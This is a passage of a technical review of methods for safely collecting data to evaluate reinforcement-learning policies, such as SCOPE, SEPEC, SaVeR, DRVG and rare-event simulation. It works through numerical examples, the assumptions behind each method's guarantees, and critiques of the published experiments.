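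Two tests used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In the first, each context was an image, the ten actions were the ten digits, and only the correct digit earned a reward of 1. The average squared reward was therefore 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, which is far from SEPEC's assumption and makes the test harder. The evaluator had 1,000 trials to compare two policies, a decision tree and a logistic regression, each trained on 1,000 images. The second test used the linear model, with 100 images as the actions and 100 trials. Wan and colleagues report largely the same pattern as in the simulations. In the linear test, SEPEC had slightly higher power than its version without a safety limit, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they attribute it to numerical error in the optimization.

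### SaVeR in four environments

Mukherjee and colleagues compare SaVeR with an oracle, which knows the reward variances, and with "safe on-policy" sampling, which runs the target policy when the safety budget allows and the baseline otherwise. They also compare it with SEPEC in the two one-step tests. SaVeR had a lower MSE than safe on-policy sampling in all four tests and than SEPEC in both one-step tests.

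The first test has 11 actions besides the baseline. The baseline has a safety value of 0.5 and the best action 0.9, and both are almost noiseless. The other ten actions have safety values of 0.02 to 0.03 and a reward variance of 40. The target policy takes the baseline and the best action 40% of the time each, and divides the remaining 20% among the ten noisy actions.

These settings are enough to calculate roughly how accurate each method should be after many trials. The table uses ε = 0.25, the tolerance in the tree and gridworld tests, and assumes that SEPEC has no earlier data.

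| Design | Trials of noisy, unsafe actions | n × MSE |
|---|---|---|
| SEPEC | 8% | 20 |
| Safe on-policy | 20% | 8.0 |
| SaVeR's switching rule | 26% | 6.1 |
| Best safe shares | 60% | 2.7 |
| Best shares without a safety limit | 99% | 1.6 |

SEPEC does badly for two reasons. The baseline always takes the same action, so SEPEC has to take that action on at least 75% of trials. SEPEC also has no information that the noise is concentrated in ten of the actions. Safe on-policy sampling never needs to fall back on the baseline here, because the target policy's safety value of 0.565 is higher than the baseline's.

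SaVeR should have an MSE about 24% lower than safe on-policy sampling, which is a modest advantage. It misses most of the possible improvement because it refills its budget with the baseline instead of the best action, which is safer. However, Mukherjee and colleagues write that in this test SaVeR took the best action often enough to make up for the unsafe ones. That doesn't match the published rule, under which SaVeR would hardly ever take the best action after the initial exploration. If the program did refill the budget with the best action, the graphs show results for a more efficient method than the one the theorems cover.

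The second test takes its rewards from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The 30 actions are films, and the evaluator has 8,000 trials. The target policy again takes each of two actions 40% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues set the safety values themselves, making the films with the noisiest ratings the least safe, so the test is closer to a simulation than to a trial on a real recommendation system.

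The third test is a tree with 15 states and two actions in each. The target policy takes a nearly noiseless action 95% of the time and a very noisy one (variance 20) 5% of the time. This setup strongly favors a variance-reducing method, because on-policy sampling rarely tries the action that causes most of the error. Without a safety limit, ReVar's formula would reduce the MSE to about 22% of the on-policy MSE. SaVeR had a lower MSE than safe on-policy sampling and eventually matched the oracle.

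In the fourth test, a 4×4 gridworld, the target policy moves right or down 90% of the time. The left and up moves are supposed to be much noisier, but the paper lists a variance of 0.01 for all four moves. Choosing actions by their noise would gain little if the variances were equal, so the figure for left and up is probably a misprint, and nobody can repeat the test from the published settings. SaVeR again matched the oracle, even though paths in the gridworld overlap.

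The tree and gridworld tests assume that when the safety budget is negative, the learner can observe the baseline's value exactly without running an episode. In a real system, the evaluator would have to spend time running the baseline to refill the budget. The assumption appears to apply to safe on-policy sampling as well, so it doesn't necessarily favor SaVeR, but it could make both methods look faster than they would be in practice.

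### Comparing results across the papers

| | SCOPE | SEPEC | SaVeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Target's value | Difference between target and baseline | Target's value |
| Safety reference | Target | Baseline | Baseline |
| Information at the start | 1,000 logged episodes | 100 logged trials and a prior (main simulation) | Baseline's safety value |
| Largest ratio of noise variances between actions | Not set directly | 1 (main simulation) | 400,000 (first test) |
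| Tested against | ODI, ROS, on-policy | Mixture, Safe Optimal Design, A/B test, uniform | Safe on-policy, SEPEC |

Of these three methods, only SaVeR and SEPEC have been compared directly, in SaVeR's paper. Each method did well in problems that suited it. In their main simulation, Wan and colleagues gave every action the same noise, as SEPEC assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues made the noise extremely unequal, which SaVeR exploits. A fairer test would vary how unequal the noise is and show where one method starts to outperform the other.

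SCOPE's savings can't be compared with those of SEPEC or SaVeR, because SCOPE's savings are relative to the target policy's cost, while SEPEC and SaVeR have to stay close to a baseline.

Results for the same method vary between papers. ROS needed about 0.83 times as many steps as on-policy evaluation in Liu and colleagues' 27,000-state gridworld, but its relative variance was 0.99 in Chen and colleagues' gridworld of the same size. ODI's results were more stable, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.48, and the two papers' results agree on the robots. But Liu and Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

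No one seems to have published an independent replication of the SCOPE, SEPEC or SaVeR experiments in 2025 or 2026, or reported using these methods on a real plant, robot or website. The closest outside evidence comes from Goodall and colleagues, who used ODI's design in learning algorithms without limiting cost.

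## Which assumptions do the guarantees need?

SCOPE's theorems assume that the evaluator knows the exact rewards, costs and transition probabilities, but the algorithm has to estimate them from logs. The consequences depend on which input is wrong, and the table shows them for one error at a time.

| What is wrong | Biased estimate? | Less accurate design? | Cost limit at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
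| Estimated rewards | No, if coverage holds | Yes | No |
| Estimated costs | No | Possibly | Yes |
| An action's value, wrongly estimated as zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recorded action probabilities | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Transition probabilities, because the system has changed since the logs | No, if coverage holds | Yes | Yes |

### When a cost estimate is too low

In the two-action example, with rewards of 1 and 3 and expected costs of 1 and 2, suppose the second action usually costs 1, like the first, but one trial in 100 ends in an accident with a cost of 101. Logs with 50 trials of this action have a 61% chance of containing no accident. If they contain none, both actions appear to cost 1, so every policy appears to meet the limit even with ε = 0, and SCOPE picks the zero-variance policy, (¼, ¾). Its true expected cost is 1.75, 17% above the target policy's.

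Some errors in the cost estimates cancel out because SCOPE calculates the limit from the same estimates. If every estimate is half the true value, the limit halves too and the design stays the same. The danger comes from underestimating the cost of actions that the behavior policy takes more often than the target policy does.

Chen and colleagues give no bound on how far the true cost can exceed the limit after learning from a given number of logged steps. They recommend on-policy evaluation when the logs are very small, but don't say how much logged data is enough. Similar guarantees exist for related problems. Zuo and colleagues describe exploration methods that start from a known safe baseline and, with high probability, keep every episode within a budget for expected cost. Those methods aim to learn a good policy rather than evaluate a given one.

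An evaluator could make SCOPE more cautious by requiring the limit to hold for every cost consistent with the logs, as Wan and colleagues do for rewards. After 50 trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 5.8%. If an accident adds 100 to the cost, the second action's expected cost could be as high as 6.8. With ε = 0.1, the behavior policy could then take that action on at most 57% of trials. The variance would be 0.54, compared with 0.18 if the evaluator knew the costs and 1 for on-policy evaluation.

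The margin for error shouldn't depend on how much the observed costs vary, because 50 accident-free trials all have the same cost. Zuo and colleagues therefore base their margins for cost only on the number of trials.

One limit works without any cost data:

μ(a) ≤ (1 + ε) π(a) for every action a

If this holds, the expected cost of one decision can't exceed the target policy's by more than a fraction ε, for any nonnegative costs. With ε = 0.1, the second action's probability can rise to 55%, which lowers the variance to 0.65. But the factors of 1 + ε multiply over a sequence of decisions. To stay within 10% over a day of 288 steps, the evaluator could raise an action's probability by only about 0.03% per step, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

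### When an action drops out

Wrong reward estimates usually only make the evaluation less accurate. The exception is an action whose value is wrongly estimated as zero, because the design may then leave the action out.

Suppose that action A always earns 2, while action B earns 100 on 1% of trials and nothing on the rest. The target policy takes each action half the time, so its true value is 1.5. Logs with 50 trials of B have a 61% chance of missing the rare event. If they miss it, B appears to be worth nothing, so the design never takes it. Every new trial then gives an estimate of exactly 1, and nothing in the new data reveals the error.

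Liu and colleagues fit functions that can only be positive, which avoids an exact zero but may not help much. If the behavior policy takes B once in 1,000 trials, the estimate is unbiased again, but in 99% of cases an evaluation with 1,000 trials will still give an estimate of about 1, and in most of the others about 51.

The evaluator also has to know the actual probabilities with which the system chose its actions. Suppose the software records probabilities of 40% and 60% for two actions, but a safety override makes the real split 50–50. If the target policy is also 50–50, the weights should all be 1. Weights computed from the recorded probabilities instead average 1.04 per decision, and their product averages 1.63 after an hour of five-minute steps. If rewards are constant, the estimate of the reward at the end of that hour will be 63% too high on average.

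### Mixing in the target policy

A common protection against a bad design is to run the target policy part of the time. If w is its share, the policy for one decision becomes

μ′(a) = w π(a) + (1 − w) μ(a)

Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. It restores coverage and caps every importance weight at 1/w. If μ already had coverage, the mixture's variance is at most w times the variance under the target policy plus 1 − w times the variance under μ. Mixing in 20% of the target policy therefore loses at most 20% of the variance reduction from a well-designed μ.

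The table shows the effect in the two-action example. The good design is (¼, ¾), and the bad one is (¾, ¼), which results from a guess that swaps the two actions' rewards.

| Share of target policy | Variance with good design | Variance with bad design | Expected cost of good design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.33 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 3.86 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 2.40 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

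Mixing in the target policy limits the damage from a bad design but doesn't remove it. In the example where B drops out, giving the target policy a 20% share makes the estimate unbiased, but its variance is 249, five times the on-policy variance. The mixture needs about 1,000 trials to reach a lower MSE than the biased design, while on-policy evaluation needs about 200.

With many decisions, it matters when the mixing happens. If the evaluator mixes at every step with w = 0.2, each weight can be as large as 5, and the product over an hour can reach 244 million. The alternative is to choose one of the two policies at random before each episode and run it to the end. Write Pπ and Pμ for the products of the two policies' action probabilities along the episode. The correct weight is then

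Pπ / (w Pπ + (1 − w) Pμ)

which is never more than 5, however long the episode.

Choosing a policy once per episode is also safer, because the expected cost is then an average of the two policies' costs. Mixing at every step can violate a limit that both policies meet. Suppose the target policy enters a risky state in 10% of episodes and has an expected cost of 2 there, for a total of 0.2. The behavior policy always enters that state but takes only zero-cost actions there, so its expected cost is 0. If the evaluator mixes them equally at every step, the system enters the risky state 55% of the time and takes the target policy's actions there half the time. The expected cost is 0.55, nearly three times the target policy's. Choosing once per episode gives an expected cost of 0.1.

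### What SaVeR and SEPEC need

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the transition probabilities. SaVeR's estimator needs them because it combines average rewards without importance weights. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.3, but the evaluator's model uses 0.2. The estimated value is then 2 instead of 3, and more trials of the action don't correct it unless the evaluator also updates the model. SaVeR's safety budget depends on the same probabilities, so a wrong model can also make an unsafe policy look safe.

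The evaluator must also know the baseline's safety value. If the true value is 10 but the evaluator uses 9, a tolerance of 10% puts the floor at 8.1, which is 19% below the true value. Years of records may give a good estimate, but a cooling controller's winter average is of little use for estimating its summer average.

Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the baseline always takes the same action in a given state. They consider this reasonable for hand-designed controllers, but a website that already randomizes its recommendations wouldn't meet it. The switching rule could still run with a randomized baseline, but the proofs wouldn't apply because they replace unsafe trials with trials of a single safe action. The accuracy theorem also needs a tree-shaped problem and a very large number of steps.

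SEPEC's designs instead assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise has a known upper limit. Negative rewards break the safety guarantee. Suppose the baseline always takes an action that earns 1, and ε = 0.1. SEPEC's floors reserve 90% of trials for that action but let the evaluator use the other 10% for any action, including one that earns −10. The average reward would then be −0.1 instead of at least 0.9. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive repairs the proof, but the allowed 10% loss is then a fraction of the baseline's shifted reward instead of its original reward.

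When SEPEC uses earlier data to loosen its floors, it also requires the frequency of each context. Suppose the baseline earns 1 from every visitor, and the behavior policy earns 0.7 from morning visitors and 1.1 from evening visitors. If the two groups are equally large, the policy averages 0.9, which just meets a 10% tolerance. If 70% of visitors actually come in the morning, it averages 0.82 and breaks the limit.

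### When the system changes

The system may no longer match the logs or simulator by the time the trials begin. Importance sampling with coverage still gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value in the system as it is during the trials, because its weights don't depend on the transition probabilities. But the estimate may have high variance if the behavior policy was designed for the old system.

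In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning*, the August 2026 paper on transition errors, Chen and colleagues choose the behavior policy that does best in the worst case:

minimize over μ the maximum over p of Var(estimate under μ and p)

Here p ranges over a set of transition probabilities that the evaluator considers possible.

For example, suppose a target policy takes two actions equally often. The first always earns 1. The second earns 0 unless it causes a fault, which earns −10. According to the simulator, the chance of a fault is 0.25%, but in the real system it might be as high as 4%.

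| Behavior policy | Variance if faults occur 0.25% of the time | Variance if faults occur 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, (½, ½) | 0.39 | 2.41 |
| Best for the simulator, (⅔, ⅓) | 0.32 | 3.29 |
| Best in the worst case, (⅓, ⅔) | 0.61 | 2.16 |

The simulator-based design does 36% worse than on-policy evaluation if faults are more common than expected. The robust design does better than both in that case, but it has almost twice the variance of the simulator-based design if the simulator is right.

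The algorithm, Double-Loop Robust Variance Gradient (DRVG), alternates between two searches. The inner loop fixes the behavior policy and changes the simulator's transition probabilities to make the variance as large as possible. Its gradient is

average of (Ĝ − J)² × gradient of the log-probability of the episode's transitions

where Ĝ is the episode's estimate and J is the average estimate. The update therefore makes transitions more likely if they occur in episodes whose estimates are far from the average. An optional penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones. The outer loop then adjusts the behavior policy to reduce the variance under these probabilities, using the same gradient as BPG.

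If a simulator doesn't let the user change its transition probabilities, Chen and colleagues reweight the simulated episodes by the ratio of the new probabilities to the original ones. This ratio is squared in the variance they maximize, but appears only once in the variance of the changed system. The inner loop therefore includes noise from the reweighting in the variance it maximizes, and may find a different worst case.

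After n rounds of the outer loop, the worst-case variance is within

DL/√n + average error of the inner loop

of the best possible. D is the width of the range of allowed policy parameters, and L grows in proportion to C²ᵀT³, where C is the largest importance weight for one decision and T is the number of steps. Take the mild mismatch from earlier, with weights up to 1.25, over an hour of five-minute steps, and set the other constants to 1. The bound then requires about 270 billion rounds to bring the first term down to 1. These rounds use a simulator rather than a plant, and actual progress may be far faster, but the theorem gives little practical assurance.

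The second term also matters. The theorem needs the inner loop to come close to the worst transition probabilities, but Chen and colleagues prove only that it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. That point may be only a local maximum, and other transition probabilities may be much worse.

Chen and colleagues tested DRVG on an inventory problem and three randomly generated problems, the largest with 30 states and 15 actions. In each, they evaluated 30 target policies, ranging from nearly optimal to random, with 30 runs per policy. In one test, they searched for the transition probabilities that were worst for each method. DRVG's variance rose the least, while BPG's and ROS's rose more than on-policy evaluation's. In a second test, they ran every method on the same altered system, which they chose to be as bad as possible for on-policy evaluation. That choice favors the other methods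 over on-policy evaluation. DRVG had the lowest variance. They present the results only as graphs and didn't include ODI or SCOPE.

DRVG has no cost limit. In the fault example, the robust design takes the fault-prone action two-thirds of the time, so if faults occur 4% of the time, it causes a third more faults per trial than the target policy. A safe version would have to meet its cost limit under every set of transition probabilities that the evaluator considers possible. The limit would also change from one set to another, because it depends on the target policy's cost.

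### Safe data contain little information about danger

Very safe logs give an evaluator few examples of harm to learn from. If one episode in 1,000 ends in an accident, estimating the accident rate to within about 10% takes around 100 accidents, or 100,000 episodes, which is about 270 years at one episode a day. Checking a limit set 10% above the target policy's expected cost requires roughly this precision, so it becomes harder as the target policy becomes safer.

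Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that having too few examples of violations can undermine algorithms that learn to be safe, a problem they call the safety paradox. As a policy improves, it breaks the rules less often and produces fewer of these examples. The algorithm's estimate of which states are dangerous may then get worse, which makes the policy less safe again.

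Their analysis uses a danger score for each state,

F = average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. The score is close to 1 if a violation is near and 0 if it never happens. Suppose the algorithm estimates F by averaging over K runs from the same state. If N has mean m and standard deviation σ, the average relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γᵐ

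A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a safer policy has a σ at least as large as that of a less safe one. Its mean m is also larger, so this upper bound on the error is higher.

The bound can rise far more than the error. For example, with γ = 0.99, 100 runs, and N following a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean, increasing the mean from 20 steps to 200 raises the bound from about 2% to 760%, but the typical error only from about 1% to 8%. The second term of the bound doesn't shrink as K grows, although the real error does. The theorem covers only states from which both policies will eventually violate the safety constraints and where each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the violation closer, so it doesn't apply to a policy that reliably stays away from danger.

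Yang and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence. They trained a second policy to seek out violations while staying close to the main one. When more than 95% of recent states appeared safe, the second policy collected half of the new data, and importance weights corrected for the difference between the two policies. They compared nine algorithms in 14 simulated robot environments. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all environments by the end of training. With it, violations were about ten times as common in most environments, and the estimated danger scores were more accurate in the four environments where Yang and colleagues measured them. The method had the lowest average cost of the nine and nearly tied for the highest reward.

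Yang and colleagues intend this method for simulators, where violations do no damage. On a real plant, the method would cause the harm that safe data collection is supposed to prevent. SCOPE takes riskier actions less often than a design based only on variance would, so engineers who use its data to design the next evaluation will know less about those actions. This gap can grow over repeated evaluations.

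### Finding the safe region

Safety limits can also make a problem less noisy. Zuo and colleagues showed this in October 2026 for limits that apply at every step. Their safe region contains the actions that meet the cost threshold and always leave another safe action available. If the region excludes the actions with the most unpredictable consequences, returns vary less within it. For any safe policy, the variance that comes from random transitions is at most

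¼ S² B

where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path, and S is the largest difference in future reward between the states that one action might lead to. For example, if each random transition is a fair coin toss for a reward of 0 or 1, six of them contribute a variance of 1.5. Forbidding actions so that only two remain lowers this to 0.5. Zuo and colleagues constructed problems that reach the bound exactly and differ only in their costs.

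The bound comes from work on learning a good policy, but it also applies to evaluating a deterministic target policy that always stays in the safe region. This is useful because the bound limits the noise from the environment, which a behavior policy can do little to reduce. If the target policy is random, its action choices add further variance, which methods like SCOPE can reduce.

Finding the safe region is the difficult part. If an action's expected cost exceeds the threshold by Δ, the number of trials needed to detect this is proportional to 1/Δ². If the action is unsafe only because it leads to a dangerous state with probability p, the number is also proportional to 1/p. In one experiment, an action led to such a state with a probability between 5% and 40%. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm took the action 117 times on average when p was 40% and 932 times when it was 5%. It reached the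 dangerous state about 47 times in both cases, so the total excess cost was about the same. With p at 20%, reducing Δ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of visits to the dangerous state from 26 to 214. In all these cases, every safe policy had the same return in every episode, so low variance did not make the danger easier to find.

Once the algorithm detects that a state is dangerous, it must also rule out the earlier actions that lead there. In another experiment, after detecting the danger at the end of a branch, a version without this step entered the branch again about 9,900 times in 10,000 episodes, while the full algorithm never entered it again.

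The algorithm treats an action as safe until the data show otherwise, so it has to cause some harm to find the region's boundary. An evaluator who can't accept this harm has to treat actions as unsafe until evidence shows they are safe, and needs a safe region to start from. Zuo and colleagues describe a method by Shi and colleagues that avoids violations throughout learning, but it requires a known safe region and a list of the states each action can lead to.

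## When can logged data, simulators or gradual roll-outs do the job instead?

Designed data collection exposes a real system to some risk. An evaluator may be able to avoid or limit that risk by reusing old logs, testing in a simulator, or running the target policy on a small scale.

| Approach | New harm during evaluation | Main assumption | What limits accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data alone | None | The logs cover what the target policy does | Differences between the old policy and the target |
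| Simulator | None | The simulator behaves like the real system | Simulator errors, which more runs don't reduce |
| Gradual roll-out | Limited by traffic and early stopping | Harm shows up soon enough to stop | Few trials of the new policy |
| Designed data collection | Limited by a cost or reward constraint | The inputs to the design are roughly right | Noise in the system, and the constraint itself |

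### Estimating a value from old logs

Fitted Q-evaluation, which SCOPE uses to learn its inputs, can also estimate the target policy's value directly. The evaluator learns the action values from the logs and averages them over the starting states and the target policy's first actions. Errors in these values only make SCOPE's design less efficient, but they bias the direct estimate, and Jiang and Li warn that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

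Their doubly robust estimator instead uses the learned values as the baseline that it subtracts at each step. Working backward from the end of an episode, it is

D̂ₜ = v̂ₜ(s) + ρₜ (r + D̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂ₜ(s, a))

where q̂ and v̂ are the learned values. If q̂ is zero everywhere, this is the per-decision estimator. With coverage, a poor baseline still doesn't bias the estimate, but the evaluator has to learn q̂ from separate data.

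Neither method can make up for actions missing from the logs. Suppose that 20% of the time the target policy takes an action that never appears in the logs, and that action's reward could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The policy's value could then be anywhere in a range 2 wide, however many logs there are. Fitted Q-evaluation will still produce an estimate, because it extrapolates from other actions. Designed data collection can try the missing action a few times.

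### What is the best possible accuracy once the data are fixed?

The semiparametric efficiency bound measures how accurate an estimator can be without assuming a particular formula for rewards or transitions. For a large number of episodes n, the MSE of any estimator that works reliably across such systems is at least about the bound divided by n. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derive it for Markov decision processes:

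Var(v₀(s)) + Σ Eμ[wₜ(s, a)² Var(r + vₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a)], summing over steps t

Here Eμ is the average under the behavior policy. The ratio wₜ(s, a) is the target policy's chance of being in state s and taking action a at step t, divided by the behavior policy's chance of the same. If the future can depend on the whole history, the product of all the importance weights so far replaces this ratio.

The earlier example had a 50–50 target policy, a 40–60 behavior policy and 288 steps. If actions don't affect the state, and every reward has the same mean and a variance of 1, the average of w² is about 1.04 at every step. The bound under the Markov assumption is then 300, compared with 288 for on-policy data. Without that assumption, the average squared weight grows by about 4% per step, and the bound is about 3.2 million. Luo and colleagues' sensor readings were not exactly Markov, so an evaluator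 who relied on the smaller bound for their data would risk some bias.

Even the Markov bound can be huge if the old policy rarely reaches the states that the target policy visits. Suppose reaching a state takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. The target policy always chooses correctly, and the old policy does so half the time. About one logged episode in a million reaches the state, so w is about a million there.

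Kallus and Uehara's double reinforcement learning estimates both the action values and the visit ratios. It approaches the policy's true value if either estimate is right, and it reaches the efficiency bound if the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) warns that such flexible estimators can be unstable when the policy being evaluated visits different states from the policy that collected the data. It restricts the form of the action values instead, which can improve accuracy if the restriction is correct.

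Designing the behavior policy before collecting data can change w, which no estimator can do afterward. For one decision in a single state, the bound is Σ π(a)²σ(a)²/μ(a), where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the reward. The table shows a target policy that chooses each of two actions half the time. The first action's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second's has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.

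| Data | Efficiency bound | Variance of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from a 90–10 policy | 22.8 | 41.6 |
| On-policy | 5 | 6 |
| Designed policy, (¼, ¾) | 4 | 4 |

An evaluator with only the logs needs at least 4.6 times as many trials as one with on-policy data and an efficient estimator. But the table also suggests that experiments like SCOPE's may overstate how much design helps, because their baseline is a plain average of on-policy returns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that this average is generally inefficient. If the rewards in the example had no noise, the bound would be 0 for every behavior policy with coverage, so a better estimator could achieve the whole improvement without changing the behavior policy.

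Wang and colleagues also measure how uncertain an offline estimate is. They build a model from the frequencies in the logs, use it to generate many artificial data sets, and check how much the estimate varies among them. This works with incomplete episodes, but the confidence intervals are guaranteed to be accurate only as the amount of data grows.

### A lower bound as a test before deployment

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy may care more about whether it is good enough than about its exact value. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses logged data to calculate a lower bound on a policy's value that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

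A few importance weights could be enormous. In one test on a simulated car climbing a hill, the largest possible weight for one step was just under 3. Over 20 steps, weights of that size multiply to more than a billion. The largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was only about 316, but standard inequalities depend on the largest possible one.

Thomas and colleagues therefore replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c. If returns can't be negative, this can only lower their expected value, so a lower bound for the capped returns is also valid for the original ones. With Y for the average capped return and V for its sample variance across episodes, the bound is

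Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A low threshold c discards real reward, while a high one makes the last term of the bound large. The method sets c using 5% of the data and calculates the bound from the rest. In the car test, the average weighted return was 0.191, and the method gave a lower bound of 0.154, compared with about −5.8 million from Hoeffding's inequality.

The bound remains valid without coverage, because returns that the old policy could never produce count as zero. This is cautious for rewards, but it makes the target policy look safer than it is if the logs lack a harmful action, because that action's cost also counts as zero. An evaluator can avoid this by subtracting the actual cost from the largest possible cost and calculating a lower bound on the difference. Anything missing from the logs is then treated as having the largest possible cost.

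Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. With 2 million logged episodes, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. They judged that such a small guaranteed improvement might not justify the cost of switching, so they collected another 3 million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy, ran it for a million episodes and calculated the bound again. (The paper gives the final bound as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081.)

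If clicks are roughly independent, about 36,000 episodes of the new policy would have given an equally strict bound of 0.077. Using logs alone avoided new risk but took more than 50 times as many episodes. That may be worthwhile for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but collecting that many episodes would be impossible for a chiller plant with one episode a day.

### Automatic deployment

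Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use such bounds to decide when to replace a policy. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) repeats four steps:

1. Run the deployed policy and record its actions, their probabilities and the rewards.
2. Use the records to improve a candidate policy without running it.
3. Calculate confidence bounds for both policies' values.
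4. Deploy the candidate if its lower bound is at least as high as the deployed policy's upper bound.

The last step, requiring that the two intervals not overlap, is stricter than necessary. If the two estimates have independent errors of the same size, it takes twice as much data as testing the difference directly.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for the δ used in their experiments. But SEA checks after every round, and the theorem doesn't bound the chance of at least one mistake over a long run. The proof also treats the candidate policy as fixed, although SEA trains it on the same data it uses to calculate the bounds. Jiang and Li point out that importance sampling is unbiased only if the target policy doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it. Otherwise, a candidate can look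 good because it was fitted to lucky outcomes in that data.

In tests on text classification and search ranking, neither SEA nor a version of it without confidence bounds ever fell below the baseline. The version without bounds, which Jagerman and colleagues say resembles common industry practice, improved faster. On a data set of newsgroup messages, it collected 1,936 more reward than the baseline over the first 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,083 for SEA, but after a million rounds its lead over SEA was only about 4%. When clicks were almost random, SEA deployed no new policy on any of the three ranking data sets. A less cautious method did harm early on with one of them, but found improvements on the other two that SEA missed.

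### Tighter bounds from betting

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate confidence bounds by imagining a series of bets. To test whether a policy's value could be as low as m, start with a stake of 1, and after each trial multiply it by

1 + ν (Y/m − 1)

where Y is the trial's weighted reward, which can't be negative, and ν is the share of the stake that is bet. If the true value is m or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, any m for which it does.

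Suppose 1,000 trials give 100 weighted rewards of 10 and 900 of zero, averaging 1, and the largest possible weighted reward is 100. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of −2.9. Thomas and colleagues' formula with a threshold of 10 gives 0.66. Betting 2% of the stake each time gives 0.78 and doesn't require knowing that maximum.

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) also derives an upper bound from the same method. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of ρ(1 − r) is 1 minus the policy's value, so a lower bound on that average gives an upper bound on the value. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies betting to policy improvement. It uses separate validation data, which avoids SEA's problem of evaluating a policy on its own training data, and divides the allowed chance of error among the candidates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning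 For Economics* describes another approach that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds that hold for choosing a policy as well as evaluating one.

### Why rare harm needs a simulator

Data that are good for estimating reward can be poor for estimating rare harm. Suppose a target policy takes actions A and B equally often. A always earns a reward of 3 and B always earns 1. B also causes an accident once in 1,000 trials, but the reward doesn't reflect accidents. The table shows how many trials it takes to estimate the accident rate with a typical error of 10%.

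| Behavior policy | Chance of B | Trials needed | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for estimating reward | 25% | 400,000 | 100 |
| On-policy | 50% | 200,000 | 100 |
| Very cautious | 5% | 2,000,000 | 100 |
| Best for estimating accidents | 100% | 100,000 | 100 |

The policy that is best for reward needs twice as many trials as on-policy evaluation to estimate the accident rate. Every design causes 100 accidents to reach this precision, so only a simulator can reach it without real accidents.

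Even in a simulator, waiting for accidents can take too long. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, make failures more frequent by changing the environment while leaving the target policy unchanged. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), treats the environment as an adversary. As it learns the chance of failure from each state, it samples each event in proportion to the event's true probability times the chance of failure afterward, and it uses importance weights to correct for the changed sampling.

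For example, suppose another car swerves with probability 1%, and a swerve causes a crash 10% of the time. The ideal adversary makes both the swerve and the crash happen in every run, so each run has a weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is the true crash probability.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a car turned left at an intersection where the chance of a crash was 1.7 in a million. Plain simulation would need about 1.76 million episodes to have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash. APE's estimate stabilized after about 1,000. But across five runs, its estimates averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a single run might only give the right order of magnitude. On a lunar-landing task with a failure rate of 0.13%, Xu and colleagues write that APE had lower variance than plain simulation, but their table shows that APE's standard deviation was three times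 as high.

The results also show that MSE can be misleading for estimates of rare harm. At the intersection, a rival method estimated the crash probability as zero in every run, yet its root mean squared error was lower than APE's (1.7 versus 3.1 in a million). An evaluator who cares about safety should penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

APE needs a simulator with adjustable disturbances whose true probabilities are known. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), which also treats the environment as an adversary, the estimate's variance is lower when the adversary has more influence over what happens next. These estimates all depend on how well the simulator represents unlikely events. If every crash follows one kind of swerve, and that swerve is ten times as common in reality as in the simulator, the estimated crash probability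 will be a tenth of the true value.

### Correcting a simulator with real data

A small amount of real data can correct a simulator's average error. Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method, combines the two as follows:

average simulated return + average of (real return − matching simulated return)

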